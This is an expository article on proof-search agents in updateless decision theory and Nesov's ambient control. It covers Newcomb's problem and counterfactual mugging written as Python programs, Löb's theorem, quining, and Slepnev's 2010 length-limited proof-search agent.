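# Proof-search agents in updateless decision theory and ambient control

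## Programs, proofs and decisions in a fully known world

Decision theory studies how to choose well, and most of it describes the chooser from outside, with a list of options and a table of outcomes. Between 2010 and 2014 a few researchers, chiefly Vladimir Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov and Benja Fallenstein, wrote the chooser as a computer program. A proof-search agent is a program with access to its own source code and that of its surroundings. It looks for mathematical proofs that a given action leads to a given payoff, and takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. The work grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, and much of it appeared as posts there. Nobody expected to run these programs on real problems, but they serve as definitions exact enough to prove theorems about what the agent will do.

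Writing the agent as a program exposes a puzzle about what an agent compares when it chooses. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, where the procedure will select exactly one action. A world where this same program selects a different action is impossible in the way that a world where 7 times 8 is 57 is impossible. Yet choosing seems to consist of comparing what would happen under different actions, and only one of those actions is possible.

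In causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent evaluates an action by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, cutting the action off from its causes, setting it by hand, and reading off the results. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate diagram of a machine would show transistors, with no single node for "the action". They also object that the method earns low payoffs on a family of problems, the best known being Newcomb's.

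### Newcomb's problem as a program

A reliable predictor fills two boxes before an agent chooses whether to take both or only the second. The first box always holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents can no longer change and the first box adds 1,000 either way. Agents who take both get 1,000, while those who take only the second get 1,000,000.

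Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned the story into a function of three lines. With A() for the agent program and U() for the world program, it looks like this:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

Action 1 means taking only the second box, and action 2 means taking both. The first call to A(), in the line that fills the second box, serves as the predictor. The last line calls A() again to compute the winnings. Since A() is deterministic, the two calls return the same action, so the prediction is always correct. If A() returns 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and U() returns that amount. If A() returns 2, the second box is empty and U() returns 1,000.

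Neither U() nor A() takes any input, so each returns a single number that its code fixes before it runs. The agent can read both programs, so it already has all the information about the world and only has to work out what the code implies. Nesov uses the term "ambient control" for the way a decision can still determine such a fixed number.

### Updateless decision theory and the part it left open

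Slepnev writes in his post that his formalisation builds on Nesov's ambient control, which builds on Dai's UDT, which builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein write that Dai and Yudkowsky reached the central insight independently. The two accounts are compatible, since Dai drew on forum discussions when Yudkowsky's theory was still unpublished. Dai's post is dated 13 August 2009 in the *Timeline of decision theory*, and Yudkowsky's own summary followed six days later.

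Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian display shows, although no signal has passed between them, because both show the result of the same abstract computation. Yudkowsky advises an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs.

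*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) starts from a decision algorithm that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. If it returns Y instead of Z, every program that calls it on X receives Y, which Dai calls a computational consequence. Logical consequences are a wider class. They include effects on programs that never call the algorithm but call a differently written subroutine that always gives the same answer, or the first bit of that answer. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program with the algorithm somewhere inside it.

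The resulting algorithm has a built-in list of world programs that the agent cares about and a built-in utility function over the ways those programs might run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the programs' combined execution histories E. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all E of P_Y(E) × utility(E).

The algorithm never revises its weights on the world programs when X arrives, hence the later name "updateless". Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov had posed earlier that year. The agent starts with $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it foresees that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and discards the tails branch will keep its money. Dai's algorithm keeps each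 branch at its original weight of one half. If the predictor is accurate, paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 in both branches, so the algorithm pays.

In Newcomb's problem as written above, there is no input and only one world program, so there is nothing to update on. The proof-search agents took the other half of Dai's theory, choosing actions by their logical consequences. In the discussion under Slepnev's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Nesov remarked that the existing programs did not implement UDT in the strict sense, since they contained no universal prior over all possible programs. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, replied that UDT can run on top of any prior and that the universal one was never part of it. Dai's second version, UDT1.1, selects a whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once,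 so that two copies of an agent who see different numbers can coordinate on different actions. This revision makes no difference here, because a mapping with no inputs is just a single action.

The hard part of Dai's design is computing P_Y, which requires judging how the world programs run if the algorithm returns Y. This is often a question of pure mathematics whose answer the agent does not yet know. Dai called the handling of such logical uncertainty an open problem and, for the time being, assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the beliefs. A mailing-list message from January 2011, which Dai later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, still relies on this assumption. Slepnev's agent of 2010 replaces the subroutine with a search, up to a length limit, for proofs of statements of the form "A()=a implies U()=u".

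### What "implies" means

In ordinary speech, "if I take both boxes, I get 1,000" connects an act with its result. Implication in formal logic requires no such connection. "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Philo of Megara already defined the conditional this way, and Frege, Whitehead and Russell made this definition central to modern logic. The encyclopedia's article on *Indicative Conditionals* calls it "logic's first surprise", and students rarely find it obvious.

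An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If A() returns 1, then "A()=2 implies U()=1000" is true, but so are "A()=2 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000000000". We therefore can't pick out the sensible statement by checking which one is true.

A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post shows how the intuition module can lead the agent to a bad choice. In the example, a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the module assigns 99% probability to each of two statements, "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5". The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and receives 5. Because the agent took action 2, the first statement has a false premise and is therefore true. The second statement is also true. A rule that scores modules on avoiding false statements would therefore rate this module highly, even though the agent received 995 less than action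 1 would have paid. A reply in the same thread calls the distinction between truth and provability "actually the heart of decision theory".

Proof looks more promising because an implication has to be derived from something. One can derive "A()=2 implies U()=1000" from the code of Newcomb's problem alone, by assuming that A() returns 2, substituting, and adding up the boxes. No such calculation leads to "A()=2 implies U()=5". Unless the axioms are contradictory, proving that implication requires a proof that A() does not return 2, which requires analysing the agent.

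### Formal proof and Peano arithmetic

A formal system has axioms and rules of inference, and an algorithm must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof line by line, without using the meaning of the sentences. It can also find proofs by generating strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one. If a sentence has a proof, this search eventually reaches it. If not, the search runs forever without ever showing that no proof exists. A working agent therefore has to stop the search at some maximum length. The alternative is to imagine a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

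The usual system in this work is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms give the basic rules for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. They also include a principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n+1 has it whenever n does. PA has one induction axiom for every property its language can express, so there are infinitely many axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes checking whether a sentence is an axiom as routine and mechanical.

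PA is a theory of numbers, but it can deal with programs and proofs because one can code both as numbers. "A()=1" and "PA proves P" then become sentences of arithmetic. Whenever a program without inputs halts with some output, PA proves that it does, since a record of the finished computation serves as the proof.

If A() returns 1, then PA proves "A()=1", so it also proves "A() is not 2" and therefore "A()=2 implies U()=u" for every number u. These silly implications are thus provable as well as true. Whether the agent finds proofs of them before it acts depends on its design.

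### What a theory can prove about itself

A formal system S is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every sentence. If it proves both P and not-P, then for any sentence Q it can derive "P or Q" from P, and then Q from "P or Q" and not-P. An agent reasoning in such a system could prove that any action brings any payoff.

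A sound system is consistent, but it does not prove all truths. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct a sentence G that is equivalent, within PA, to "PA does not prove G". If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. He also showed, in his second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

The second theorem implies that a consistent S cannot prove "S does not prove P" for any sentence P. Such a proof would also prove that S is consistent, because an inconsistent S proves every sentence. So an agent that has found one proof for each action can't establish within S that no further, better-looking proof exists.

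The theorem also shows that a system can be consistent without being sound. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* include an exercise about the theory that results from adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, so is the new theory, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is then false, and the theory wrongly proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt. An agent using the theory could therefore act on false predictions without ever deriving a contradiction.

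The remaining piece of logic is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in answer to a question from Leon Henkin. Henkin had asked whether PA proves a sentence that is equivalent to "PA proves this sentence", the reverse of Gödel's sentence. By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong theory S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. PA therefore proves "if PA proves P, then P" only when it already proves P, even though the conditional is true for every P because all of PA's theorems are true.

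The proof parallels a trick argument that Schwarz uses to "prove" that Santa Claus exists. The proof starts with a sentence C that is equivalent, in S, to "if S proves C, then P".

1. Suppose S proves C. Then S also proves that it proves C, and from the two together it proves P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S proves "if S proves C, then S proves P".
2. By hypothesis, S proves "if S proves P, then P". Chaining the two gives "if S proves C, then P".
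3. That is C. So S has now proved C.
4. Since S has proved C, it also proves "S proves C", and with step 2 it proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines, as Norrish shows in a set of lecture slides. Let P be a contradiction. If S proved its own consistency, it would prove "S does not prove P". It would then also prove "if S proves P, then P", because S would have disproved the premise. By Löb's theorem, S would prove P and so be inconsistent.

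Suppose a program A() searches through all proofs in PA, with no length limit, and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof of "A()=1". (A program can contain a description of its own code, by a standard construction.) This program returns 1, though it may seem equally consistent for there to be no proof and for the search to run forever. PA can prove "if PA proves A()=1, then A()=1", because the search would find the proof and the program would return 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A()=1", so the search does find a proof. If both 1s in the code were changed to 2s, the same argument would show that the program returns 2, whatever the two actions are worth.

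## Ambient control: determining the output of a program that takes no input

In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is an explicit function of something the solver can set. For example, a room's temperature depends on the power of its heater, and an engineer who knows the formula looks for the power that brings the temperature closest to a target. Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that Slepnev's Newcomb program has no such control variable. Without one, asking for the best setting seems meaningless.

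The calls to A() inside U() can be removed without changing U()'s output. A() takes no input, so one can replace each call with A()'s code. The resulting longer program computes the same number, but no part of it stands out as the control variable. Ambient control is Nesov's name for determining the output of such a program through whatever logically depends on one's decision. The agent has to work out for itself what depends on its decision.

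### Three versions of Newcomb's problem

In Slepnev's version, which Nesov writes as world(), the predictor is a call to A() itself. Nesov's next version, world2(), uses a separate program for the prediction:

```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The program predictor() always returns the same action as A(), even though its code may look nothing like the code of A(), so if A() returns 2, predictor() does too. Someone who searches U2() for the agent will find it only in the last line, and may conclude that the agent controls only whether it collects the extra 1,000, which would make taking both boxes always better by 1,000. An agent that reasons this way returns 2 and gets only 1,000.

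In the comments on Nesov's post, Drahflow asked why the agent shouldn't replace the call to itself with each possible action, run the world program, and pick the action with the highest result. This works for U(), but Nesov pointed to world2(), where the substitution changes only the last line and leaves the value of predictor() fixed, so action 2 always scores 1,000 higher. The same question came up in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Slepnev conceded that his proof search adds little to plain substitution when the calls are easy to find, though it will also detect a second program that provably returns the same action.

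Nesov's world3() goes further and gives the solver an explicit control variable:

```
def U3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

The agent's payoff is U3(A()), so this is the same problem as U2(), but it now looks like the heater because it has a labelled input and a formula. Anyone who treats it that way will hold the second box fixed, see that U3(2) exceeds U3(1) by 1,000, and take both boxes. The formula correctly shows how the action enters the last line, but it leaves out the most important dependence, that of the second box on A(). Nesov calls the temptation to rely on such a formula "explicit dependence bias". He recommends plugging A() into the parameter, which turns U3 back into U2(), and then inferring all the dependencies from scratch.

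The world program need not mention the agent. The remaining call to A() in U2() could be replaced with a third program that has a different name but always returns the same action as A(). The agent could still derive the same two payoffs if it could prove the programs equal. This is why Nesov chose the word "ambient". The control has no particular location in the program, and in his words "the agent is nowhere and everywhere" until it works out how its decision matters.

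Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory already allowed a decision to have effects through more places than the agent's own body. According to Nesov, this raised the question of which dependencies a problem statement should include. Ambient control leaves them out of the problem statement and requires the agent to find them.

### How a causal agent reads the same programs

A LessWrong post from March 2012, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, and the discussion under it describe a causal decision theorist that also works on programs without inputs. This agent evaluates the world program, allowing each function inside it a limited number of steps. If a function exceeds the limit, the agent replaces its result with an unknown and continues. This produces a formula for the payoff in terms of the agent's action and the unknowns. The agent then assigns probabilities to the unknowns,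 independently of its action, and maximises the expected payoff.

Such an agent can never finish simulating a copy of itself, because the copy would have to simulate another copy, and so on. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent is therefore always one of the unknowns. Suppose the agent in U2() assigns probability p to predictor() returning 1. Taking one box has an expected payoff of p × 1,000,000, and taking both has p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever p is. An ambient agent that proves predictor()=A() compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

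In the original U(), however, this causal agent also takes one box. Both calls there are to its own function, so it knows that it influences both, according to a comment in the discussion. Its choice therefore depends on whether the predictor's code calls the agent's own function or another program with the same output, which seems a poor reason to give up 999,000. Many causal theorists would reject this reading of their theory and take both boxes in either program.

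### How the agent determines a fixed number

If the code of U2() already fixes its output, what is left for the agent to decide? Nesov answers by distinguishing what the code fixes from what the agent can find out. The argument has five steps.

1. The code of U2() fixes its output, whether or not anyone has worked it out.
2. The agent doesn't know this output. It knows some facts about the programs and can derive more, but perhaps not enough to reach the answer before it acts.
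3. Statements about the agent's own action, such as "A()=1", are usually among those it can't derive. Yet it can make "A()=1" true by returning 1, or false by returning 2.
4. From "A()=1" and what it knows about the programs, the agent can derive "U2()=1000000". From "A()=2" it can derive "U2()=1000".
5. By returning 1, the agent therefore makes "U2()=1000000" true as well.

The third step looks the most suspicious, because A() also has fixed code and will return only one of the two actions. Here "can" means only that the agent has no proof of which action it will return, and that its code returns whichever action does best in a comparison it has not finished.

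The method requires that the agent not know which action it will take. In a comment on the post, Will Sawin argued that if an agent proves it will take an action, and has time to extend the proof a little, it will not take that action. From "A()=1" it can prove that A() is not 2, and from this that taking action 2 would bring an enormous payoff, so it takes action 2. If the theory is consistent, then, the agent can't find a proof of its own action early enough to use it.

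Knowing the payoff too early would cause similar trouble. Suppose the agent had proved "U2()=1000000" before deciding. It can also prove that A()=2 implies U2()=1000. Together these show that A()=2 implies a contradiction, and therefore any payoff, including 2,000,000. The agent would take both boxes and U2() would return 1,000, contrary to what it had proved. A comment under Slepnev's post puts the general point as "Decision making is all about lack of logical transparency", meaning that the agent can't see everything that follows from its axioms. On this view, when the agent proves that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and then takes action 1, it in effect concludes that "U()=1000000" was a theorem all along.

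The output of every program that takes no input is fixed in advance, including the outputs an agent controls. For a program that always returns 7, the agent can prove that action 1 implies 7 and that action 2 implies 7. For U2(), it proves that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies 1,000, so the output depends on the decision in a way the agent can use. The fatalist's objection that a fixed output can't be controlled overlooks this difference between the two programs.

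A more serious objection starts from what programmers usually mean by control, which is that code controls a result if replacing the code changes the result. Slepnev relied on this idea in the discussion of his post, where he suggested comparing agents by the values the world program returns for different implementations of A(). This works for U(), where replacing an agent that returns 1 with one that returns 2 lowers the output from 1,000,000 to 1,000. But making the same replacement in U2() without changing predictor() raises the output to 1,001,000, because the predictor still returns 1 while the new agent takes both boxes.

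So in the programmer's sense, the agent in U2() doesn't control the prediction. It is connected to the prediction only because the two programs, as written, return the same action. After the replacement they no longer do, so the agent no longer faces the original problem, which specified an accurate predictor. "Control" may still seem the wrong word for such a connection. Whether a person has an odd or even number of eyes open depends on that person, but it sounds strange to say that anyone controls an abstract function. Nesov's view is that decision theory needs a notion of control only to supply the consequences of possible decisions so that the agent can rank them, and that anything that does this qualifies. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, but it also concerns which reasoning to build into an agent, and in U2() the agent that ignores the connection ends up with less.

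### Moral arguments

Nesov calls a statement a moral argument when proving it justifies the agent in taking a particular action. For U2() the agent can use this one:

(A()=1 implies U2()=1000000) and (A()=2 implies U2()=1000).

The two implications together form a moral argument for action 1. One of them must have a false premise and so gives no information about the world's actual output, but the agent doesn't know which one until it acts. Taking action 1 makes the premise of the first implication true, so the payoff of 1,000,000 follows.

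The word "moral" has no ethical meaning here, and the theory contains no principle that the agent ought to do what is best. One commenter supposed that the agent had an axiom that let it deduce "A()=1" from the conjunction. Nesov replied that no axiom was necessary, because the agent is simply programmed to act on the best moral argument.

This rule needs to stay outside the theory. Another commenter, under Slepnev's post, proposed a purely logical version of the agent, with an axiom that excludes inferior actions: if A()=a implies U()=u, and A()=b implies U()=v, and u is greater than v, then A() is not b. A reply warned that the axioms lead to a contradiction. Given the two implications for Newcomb's problem, the new axiom yields that A() is not 2. Since "A()=2" is now false, the theory also proves "A()=2 implies U()=2000000". This is more than the 1,000,000 for action 1, so the axiom yields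 that A() is not 1 either. But A() returns 1 or 2. The contradiction arises because the axiom applies to every true implication, including those that are true only because their premise is false, whereas the agent's program uses only the implications it has proved by the time it stops.

Moral arguments also explain why each option seems to lead to a definite, coherent future. Suppose the agent proved both that A()=2 implies U2()=1000 and that A()=2 implies U2()=2000. It could then prove that A() is not 2, which, Nesov writes, normally can't happen before the agent decides. In 2012 a reader asked why not, since deriving a contradiction from an assumption is a standard way to refute it. Nesov agreed that the refutation would be valid. But the agent could then prove any payoff for action 2, which breaks the algorithm, and he pointed to the chicken rule as a way to prevent this.

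As long as no such refutation turns up, the agent has one payoff for each action, and the collection looks like a list of possible worlds, though only one of them is possible. An agent that takes one box has proved that taking both implies U2()=1000, but "U2()=1000" contradicts the axioms. Nesov concludes that a decision problem need only define the utility of the actual world. It needn't describe alternative worlds or their value, since their apparent value arises from the proofs.

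### Preference as the definition of one number

If the agent only proves things about U(), then U() needn't be a program that anyone could run. In October 2010 Nesov restated ambient control in these terms. The agent starts with a theory such as PA and adds two new symbols, A for the actual action and U for the actual utility, along with axioms that define them. A moral argument then has the form "A=a implies U=u". The axioms for U may come from the code of a world program or from any other definition. For example, U could be 10 if program number A runs forever and 0 if it halts. No program can compute U from this definition for every A, but an agent that can prove that program number 5 runs forever has a moral argument for returning 5.

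Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. In everyday speech, a preference ranks several alternatives, but this one defines a single number, which the agent is meant to make as high as possible. The reference entry *Ambient Decision Theory*, by Nesov and others, describes this as controlling "which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines". What the definition picks out depends on what the agent does.

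The agent also needs a list of actions that it can recognise and carry out, written as plain formulas such as "1" and "2". The list excludes the symbol A, because otherwise the agent could prove "A=A implies U=U", which is true but doesn't help it choose an action. For the same reason, U doesn't count as a possible outcome.

The possible worlds are then the outcomes that appear in the moral arguments the agent proves. In Newcomb's problem, the formal language can express any whole number as an outcome, but only 1,000,000 and 1,000 appear in the proofs. In principle, an agent could ambiently control any definition. But if every action leads to the same outcome, as with the program that returns 7, the definition has only one possible world and the agent has no control over it.

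This version also recovers the ordinary utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each option. A function F counts as a utility function if the agent can prove that F(A)=U and, for each possible action a, can prove that F(a)=u for some specific possible value u. In Newcomb's problem, F(1)=1000000 and F(2)=1000. The second condition excludes the trivial function that equals U everywhere, which satisfies F(A)=U but doesn't help the agent compare actions because the agent doesn't know the value of U.

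If the agent can't refute any of the possible actions, there is only one such function on them. Suppose F and G both qualified and gave different values for action 2. Then A=2 would imply both U=F(2) and U=G(2), a contradiction, so the agent would have proved that it doesn't take action 2. Once the agent has found F, it can ignore the original definition of U and maximise F. It then faces the engineer's problem of setting a variable in an explicit formula, except that it had to derive the formula first.

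A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* objected to attaching preference to a program, because many programs compute the same function, and the function seems closer to what the agent wants than any particular way of coding it. Since the agent reads source code and has limited resources, it might prove a useful theorem about one program but not about another that computes the same function. Nesov replied that U() takes no input, so it defines one constant value, and that only the way the program defines this value matters.

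A comparison supports him. When the agent takes one box, U() returns 1,000,000, and so does a program whose only instruction is to return 1,000,000. But the agent has 999,000 at stake in U() and nothing to decide in the other program, and only the definitions show this difference. The objector could reply that the relevant function is F, which maps actions to payoffs, but finding F is most of the agent's task. Including F in the problem statement assumes that someone has already traced every dependence correctly, and U3(action) fails because this was not done.

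This reply doesn't remove the worry about arbitrariness. If the agent finds a short proof that two definitions of U are equal, it can carry every moral argument from one to the other. If it can't find such a proof in time, it may act differently under two definitions that a designer would regard as the same. Unlimited proof search wouldn't solve this, because PA also proves which action A() returns, and therefore proves every vacuous implication about the other action. Nesov told the objector that a logical theory could replace the program. The objector welcomed this because it removed much of the arbitrariness, but noted that there are still many deductive systems to choose from. Nesov said he wouldn't settle that choice.

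### Observations and policies

Unlike Dai's algorithm, which receives its observations as input, Nesov's agent takes no input. The version of Dai's algorithm closest to Nesov's agent is UDT1.1, which finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, and then only has to look up the output for the input it receives (McAllister, 2011, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*).

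Nesov's agent can skip the lookup and give a whole policy as its single output, a rule that assigns an action to each observation. In the comments on Nesov's post, Will Sawin argued that an agent should take inputs, because different experiences affect how it controls the world program and so call for different choices. Nesov replied that the agent can be seen as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice". It chooses a program with parameters that will act differently on different observations, but it makes this choice without regard to any of them. Sawin thought the various formulations would probably lead to the same results.

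This is how updatelessness enters the picture. No observation reaches the agent before it chooses, so it never has the chance to discard a branch of the problem. One can write the counterfactual mugging as a program without inputs, with action 1 for the policy of paying if asked and action 2 for refusing:

```
def U():
    heads = 0 if A() == 1 else 100
    tails = 10100 if predictor() == 1 else 100
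    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

If the agent can prove that predictor() returns the same action as A(), it can prove that action 1 implies U() returns 5,050 and that action 2 implies it returns 100, so it adopts the policy of paying. Seeing the coin land heads doesn't change the coin's probabilities, because they are part of U() and therefore part of the agent's preference. Nesov holds that a formal agent can't learn about its preference by observation and can only work out more of what the definition implies. Observations affect how a plan plays out and which plans are worth preparing first. He accepted that the theory would eventually need a notion of observation, just as it would need one of computing time.

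Choosing a whole policy in advance takes a lot of computation. Two actions and ten possible observations already give 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and a realistic stream of sense data would give far too many to check one by one.

Ambient control and updatelessness are separate ideas, even though Dai's theory contains both. *Ambient Decision Theory* describes its subject as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition module with first-order logic, and treats the refusal to update as a different aspect of UDT.

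Replacing intuition with logic also changes what the agent needs to know. McAllister notes that Dai's intuition module doesn't strictly need the source code of the world programs, only enough information to assign probabilities to their histories. A proof about U(), by contrast, has to start from a definition of U(), and the agent either can find such a proof or can't. In the comments on Nesov's post, Sawin considered the most pressing question to be how to deal with worlds so complicated that the agent can't prove anything certain about them in a reasonable time. He suggested a proof system for uncertain proofs, which would have to do much of what Dai had assumed his intuition module could do.

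## The 2010 agent that searches for proofs up to a length limit

An agent that uses ambient control has to find moral arguments and act on the best one. In August 2010 Slepnev described about the simplest program that does this. It tries every string of symbols up to some maximum length, keeps those that are valid proofs of statements of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", and returns the action with the largest u. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes the program in a few sentences of English and leaves most of the construction to the reader. The program needs its own source code as data and a way to express "A() returns 1" in the language of arithmetic.

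### How a program quotes itself

The obvious way to give a program its own text is to put the text inside it in quotation marks. This can't work, because the program would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to store a template with a gap in it, and to fill the gap with the template. Two lines of Python are enough:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t'
me = t % t
```

The first line stores a string in which %r marks a gap, \n stands for a line break and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the string, so the variable me holds the exact text of both lines. To build an agent this way, one adds the rest of its code to both the program and the string. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

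The agent also needs the text of U(). Slepnev (2011) points out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the complete definition of U() includes the definition of A(), because U() calls A(). The simplest approach is to put both programs in one file and let the template cover the whole file.

Logicians do the same thing with sentences by means of the diagonal lemma. For any formula B(x) with one variable, the lemma provides a sentence G such that S proves "G if and only if B(g)", where g is the code number of G. The construction uses the same trick:

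1. Let sub(n) be the code number of the sentence that results from taking formula number n and writing the number n in place of its variable.
2. Let f be the code number of the formula "B(sub(x))".
3. Let G be the sentence "B(sub(f))", which is formula number f with f in place of x.
4. By the definition of sub, sub(f) is the code number of G. S can verify this by calculation, so it proves that G holds if and only if B(g) does.

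The third step corresponds to "t % t" in the Python program. If B(x) means "S does not prove sentence number x", then G is Gödel's sentence.

The relation between quining and the diagonal lemma came up in the discussion of Slepnev's earlier post *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by searching for proofs about each other. A reader asked how to turn the lemma's sentence into an actual string of code. Slepnev answered with a quine and admitted that he had assumed the two tricks were the same. They are closely related, but quining gives a program its exact text, while the lemma gives a sentence that S proves equivalent to a statement about the sentence's own code number. Quining is enough for an agent that is a program. Nisan needed the lemma in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) because he rewrote a later version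 of the agent as a formula of arithmetic whose definition mentions the formula itself.

### Turning "A() returns 1" into arithmetic

PA can express only statements about numbers, addition and multiplication, so "A()=1" has to abbreviate such a statement. The translation starts from a record of the program's run, which is a list of snapshots, each showing the contents of memory and the next instruction. The first snapshot shows the starting state, each later one follows from the one before by a single instruction, and the last shows the output.

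A snapshot can be coded as a number, and so can a list of numbers. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 can be coded as 2^3 × 3^1 × 5^2 = 600, and factoring 600 recovers the list. "A()=1" abbreviates "there is a number that codes a complete record of A() ending with output 1". Gödel showed how to define the powers and the rest of the coding using only addition and multiplication.

This translation works even in Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory that has PA's basic rules for addition and multiplication but no induction. Every computable function has a formula that represents it, meaning that Robinson arithmetic proves the formula for every correct pair of input and output and disproves it for every incorrect pair. In the simplest case, the program has no inputs. For example, if A() returns 1, Robinson arithmetic proves "A()=1" and disproves "A()=2".

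These proofs, however, follow the program's run step by step, so they are at least as long as the run. That makes them useless to an agent whose run takes far more steps than its length limit. PA often has shorter proofs, because induction can establish facts about a run without tracing every step. For example, PA can prove that A() never has two different outputs, since two records of the same program start in the same state and, if they agree at one step, agree at the next. This proof is short no matter how long A() runs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), restating a later version of Slepnev's model, assumes that such basic facts have easy proofs.

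### The search

With these parts in place, one can write the agent in a few lines. N is the length limit, measured in bits:

```
def A():
    code = the text of this file, including A() and U()
    best_action = 2
    best_utility = -infinity
    for string in all strings of at most N bits:
        if string is a proof in S, about the programs in code,
           of "A()=a implies U()=u", with a in {1, 2}:
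            if u > best_utility:
                best_action = a
                best_utility = u
    return best_action
```

Both a and u must be plain numbers. The starting value of best_action matters only if the search finds nothing. When a reader asked about this case, Slepnev suggested returning a random action or 0.

The test has to include the check that a is 1 or 2. If the agent also collected theorems about action 3 and only refused to perform it at the end, PA could quickly prove that A() never returns 3, and therefore that A()=3 implies U()=1000000000. The agent would then rank this vacuous theorem above all the useful ones.

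The reader who asked about an empty search also worried that the program might never stop. If U() computes the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of A(), and A() has to work out U(), each copy seems to call the other forever. Slepnev replied that A() treats "A()" as text that occurs in proofs and never calls itself. There are finitely many strings of at most N bits, and checking each one takes finite time, so the program always halts.

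The order of the strings makes no difference either, except when two actions tie for the highest utility. The limit applies to a proof's length, not its position in the search, so every correct implementation covers the same set of proofs. This was the reply, in the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, to some readers who argued that the result of such a program must depend on the implementation of the proof checker.

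### Newcomb's problem

In the original version of the problem, U() calls A() once to fill the second box and once to compute the winnings. The two useful theorems are "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". Each has a short proof, which consists of assuming its action, substituting that action for both calls and adding up the winnings.

Neither proof uses anything about how A() works. In arithmetical terms, assuming "A()=2" means assuming that there is a record of A() that ends with output 2. The proof inserts this record into a record of U() wherever U() calls A(), and only the last line of the inserted record matters.

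This also explains why the agent can still find the proofs when the limit is high. The proofs have to mention the code of A(), which contains N, but they don't have to trace its execution. The limit in *AI cooperation in practice* is 3^^^^3, which is six characters long but stands for a number far too large to write out in digits. Raising N this way adds a few symbols to the proofs and lets the agent consider vastly longer ones.

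The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy works the same way. Suppose both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If U() calls A() for both players' moves, the moves always match, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 never appear in these proofs. U() returns 2 on the assumption that A() cooperates and 1 on the assumption that A() defects.

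### Why the agent takes one box

The agent will find both useful theorems if N is large enough, but it might also find others. Once A() returns 1, every statement of the form "A()=2 implies U()=u" is true and provable. If the search found "A()=2 implies U()=2000000", the agent would seem to have a reason to take both boxes.

Slepnev's argument is that a contradiction in the agent's reasoning about an action would destroy itself. Applied to Newcomb's problem, with S as PA, it goes as follows:

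1. Suppose the search finds two different payoffs for action 2, say "A()=2 implies U()=1000" and "A()=2 implies U()=5".
2. Together they refute "A()=2". A few more lines then prove "A()=2 implies U()=2000000".
3. The search covers every proof up to the limit, so it finds this one too, provided that N leaves room for the extra lines.
4. The agent takes the maximum over everything it has found. It therefore returns some action x for which it has a theorem "A()=x implies U()=u", with u at least 2,000,000.
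5. Since A() returns x, PA proves "A()=x", and so it proves "U()=u". But U() actually returns either 1,000 or 1,000,000, and PA proves that as well.

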